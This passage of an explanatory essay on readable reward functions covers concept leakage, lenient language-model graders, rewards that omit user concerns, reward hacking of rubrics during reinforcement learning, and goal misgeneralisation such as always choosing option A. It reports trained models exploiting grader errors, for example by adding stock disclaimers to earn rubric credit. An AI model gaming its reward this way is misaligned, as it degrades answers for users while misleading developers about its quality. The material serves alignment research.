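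The strongest argument is for showing the reward together with examples. Most of Muslimani and colleagues' participants preferred the condition with the plot, and one said the plot showed exactly which trajectories the reward had ranked differently from the expert. In the driving studies, people understood agents better with both reward bars and videos than with either alone. In the robot study, five participants preferred the explanation, five the rollout and two no guidance, so different people may need different kinds of help.

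Before training an agent, a developer can apply a candidate reward to recorded or hand-made trajectories and show a domain expert how it ranks them. The nurse would see that leaving a 63°F room cold scores 0 and heating it scores −0.4, without having to derive this from the weights. She could then check the formula to find which term caused the difference.

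## What a readable reward does not show

Even a careful reader of a reward can miss some faults. The program that measures a term may measure it incorrectly, or the reward may omit something important. During training, the agent may also find loopholes in the reward, or learn a different goal even when the reward is correct.

### Scores that carry more than their names

Suppose a chatbot's reward includes ten times an accuracy score between 0 and 1. Two answers are equally accurate, but the scoring network gives the short one 0.91 and the much longer one 0.99. The long answer earns 0.8 more reward. The display lists this under accuracy, although the difference came from length. This is *concept leakage*, in which the score for a named concept carries information that isn't part of the concept.

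*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) illustrates leakage with a program that must tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using scores for only two digits, such as 4 and 5. If the scores are yes or no, the other eight digits, four odd and four even, all get "no" twice, so the program can only guess on them. Fractional scores differ slightly between digits, and the program can use those differences to do better.

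A formal definition uses mutual information, I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), a concept leaks information about the final output Y if

I(learned score; Y) > I(true concept label; Y)

Training the scores together with the final output encourages leakage, but *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found leakage even in concepts unrelated to the task. Accurate scores can leak too. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes testing for leakage by comparing predictions made from the learned scores with predictions made from the true labels. If the learned scores predict the output better, they contain information that the labels do not.

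The simplest remedy is to learn the concepts separately and round each score to yes or no. In the chatbot example, both answers would then earn 10. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* notes that, by definition, such a model cannot leak. But *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) warns that forcing a model to use only its named concepts can make it substantially worse at the task.

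These studies concern classifiers, so applying their findings to rewards is an inference. That inference is reasonable for the reward model of Laguna and colleagues because it learns attribute scores and people's overall preferences at the same time. Close agreement with GPT-4o on each attribute would not rule out leakage.

### Clear criteria with unreliable graders

A rubric item can be clear and still depend on a language model's opaque judgement of whether a response meets it. One medical item requires a response to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. The model might wrongly accept a response that says only that blood volume increases.

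Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happens. They compared several graders with a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical judgements and 76% of science ones, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both. When GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the panel, it was usually too generous. In 19.8% of science judgements it accepted an item that the panel rejected, and in 4.4% it rejected an item that the panel accepted.

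The researchers then examined 53,447 cases in which a grader gave credit during training that all three panel members refused. The cases fell into three groups of similar size:

- The response met only part of an item with several parts (36.0%).
- The grader inferred something that the response never stated (34.6%).
- The response covered a related idea or the general topic, but not the specific claim (29.4%).

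Under the instructions, graders were to accept an item only if the response met every part of the item. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many of these mistakes as GPT-4o-mini, but in nearly the same proportions.

A developer can therefore reduce the problem by using a better grader, and probably by writing items that each make a single claim. People can also check individual items. For example, a doctor can look for the sentence about plasma volume. The panel is also imperfect, since its members agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

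### Considerations that are missing

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied what happens when a reward leaves out something people value. Their model makes these assumptions:

- People care about several attributes and always prefer more of each.
- The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum level.
- The reward depends on only some of the attributes and increases with each of those.
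- The agent keeps optimising until the reward is as high as it can get.

They proved that if this process settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the reward ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to improve an attribute in the reward, and earn more reward, so the process would not yet have settled.

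Suppose a chatbot divides ten units of effort among accuracy, tone and privacy. The benefit to users from each attribute is the square root of the effort put into it, so each extra unit helps less than the one before. The reward counts only accuracy and tone.

| Accuracy | Tone | Privacy | Reward | Total benefit to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.65 | 5.48 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4.00 | 5.41 |
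| 4.5 | 4.5 | 1 | 4.24 | 5.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 4.47 | 4.47 |

The reward increases with each row while the benefit to users falls. Adjusting the weights doesn't protect privacy. If the developer doubles the weight on accuracy, the best split becomes 8, 2 and 0.

The harm depends on how low the omitted attribute can go. If a separate safeguard kept privacy at 3 or above, the agent would choose 3.5, 3.5 and 3, and users would get 5.47, almost the maximum. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the loss can be arbitrarily large if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and extreme trade-offs eventually become impossible or undesirable.

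"Consequences of Misaligned AI" offers two remedies for a reward that omits attributes people care about. One is to prevent the agent from changing any omitted attribute, which is difficult when nobody has a full list of them. The other is to revise the reward regularly. In the paper's model of a system that recommends online content, optimising an incomplete reward helped at first and did harm later, so a timely revision could preserve the early gains. Revision works only if the agent does not waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

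The theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (NeurIPS 2020) describes an idealised agent that optimises without limit. The paper's published meta-review records a concern about whether the results apply to current real-world settings. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk for their own rubric, that optimisation may shift towards behaviours the rubric omits.

A readable reward makes omissions easier to look for, because a nurse can list what matters to her residents and compare her list with the reward's terms. The comparison will not reveal a concern that is missing from both.

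### Responses that exploit a rubric

Grading mistakes and omissions do more damage once a model trains on them. In separate runs, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical prompts and 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric, and either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B supplied the reward. The panel graded the same responses but was not used in training.

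At regular intervals, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the rubric items the model had just started to receive credit for were rejected by all three panel members. If the model gained credit for ten equally weighted items and the panel unanimously rejected four, this *exploitation rate* would be 40%.

| Grader used in training | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
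| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Eventually, most of the new credit given by the weaker grader was undeserved. On HealthBench, the separate medical test, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving when training ended.

Better grading did not solve the whole problem. The researchers asked the panel to compare the original model's responses with those of the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

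The makeup of the rubrics may explain this. Items that reward a response for containing something had 90.2% of the weight, and items that check for errors or unwanted content had 8.6%. It is easier to list facts that belong in an answer than all the ways an answer can mislead. The trained model met more of the items that reward content (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of those that check for problems. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of an item that rewards a recommendation to consult a healthcare provider, which a model can satisfy by adding a stock disclaimer.

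Mahmoud and colleagues present this explanation as a correlation. They did not rebalance the rubrics to test it, and they trained only one model for each main setting. Their final judges were also language models, which may share blind spots.

Several groups have proposed defences. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) remove a random subset of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so the model never has a fixed target to exploit. Removing 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes how to repair rubrics before training. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) study grader bias by giving a grader known biases and tracking when a model starts to exploit them.

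It is unclear whether models exploit readable rewards more or less than neural ones. *RubricArmor* describes both as exploitable, but Mahmoud and colleagues trained models only on rubrics, so they have no exploitation rates for neural reward models to compare with. Go and colleagues' experiments favour readable rewards, since their 14-attribute reward stayed closer to the gold reward than an ordinary reward model did. However, they only selected the best response from a set, which puts less optimisation pressure on a reward than reinforcement learning does. A fair comparison would need equally capable graders and reward models, because Mahmoud and colleagues' results varied so much with the grader.

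### The wrong goal from a correct reward

Even a complete and accurately measured reward doesn't determine what an agent learns. In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than the reward from training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations, including the CoinRun agent that ran right instead of getting the coin. In another game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest required a key. Keys were scarce during training. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent collected them all before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

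The same failure occurs in language models. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained ten models on multiple-choice mathematics problems in which the correct answer was always option A, and the reward for a correct answer was always accurate. They then tested them on 135 new problems with the correct answers in random positions. Llama 3.1 8B chose A 94% of the time and got 31% of the answers right. After training on the same problems with shuffled answers, it had chosen A 26% of the time and got 82% right.

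The models still had at least some of their mathematical ability. According to a language model that judged the reasoning, Qwen2.5-3B reached the correct answer in its reasoning and then chose a wrong option on about 66% of the problems. A stricter check, which looked only for the correct final number in the reasoning, gave 19%. Some models, including the larger Qwen2.5 models, resisted the shortcut.

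The fault was in the training problems, where the correct option was always A, so a person reading only "one point for the correct option" would not find it. Someone who could also see the problems might ask whether a simpler rule, such as "always choose A", would earn the same reward. This check is useful, but it requires someone to think of the simpler rule.

An agent's goal may also come from an earlier stage of training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 96 agents to find one object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then a second object. They trained another 12 agents on a single object. The agents' choices between pairs of objects were consistent enough for a simple ranking to predict about 90% of held-out comparisons. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for colours and shapes that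 the second object lacked. Someone who read only the latest reward would therefore miss part of the explanation for an agent's behaviour. Brown and Young could predict much of this behaviour from the full training history, though only in simple mazes.

The usual remedy is more varied training. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Preventing the problem may be easier than fixing it afterwards. Mishra and colleagues gave their models 200 further training steps with shuffled answers. Some recovered, but two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B models still chose A about 84% of the time on a small test of other subjects.

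### Overconfidence and correction

A clear display could make matters worse if people take it as proof that a system is safe. Michaud and colleagues raised this danger about their own tools in 2020. Siu and colleagues found that readers of logical specifications were overconfident, which gives the worry some support, but the reward bars that Septon and colleagues tested improved people's answers without raising their confidence. Neither group asked people to approve a learned reward, so their studies don't show how common this kind of overconfidence would be.

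The main advantage of a readable reward is that a person who finds an error can see where it is and change it. Gaebler and colleagues found one wrong sign, on sycophancy, and corrected it without collecting new preference labels. Developers can also repair a neural reward, as Beigi and colleagues did, but only after reconstructing it approximately and collecting examples of the fault. Readability helped even with the faults in this section that a person would probably have missed by reading alone. Mahmoud and colleagues could trace undeserved credit to particular rubric items and sort 12,956 items by type to find out how few penalised errors.

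This advantage probably outweighs the risk of overconfidence, provided that developers don't rely too heavily on a review that finds no errors. Finding a real error gives the developer something specific to fix. If the reader finds none, the developer has learned much less and still needs to check the graders, look for shortcuts in the training data and test the trained agent in unfamiliar situations.
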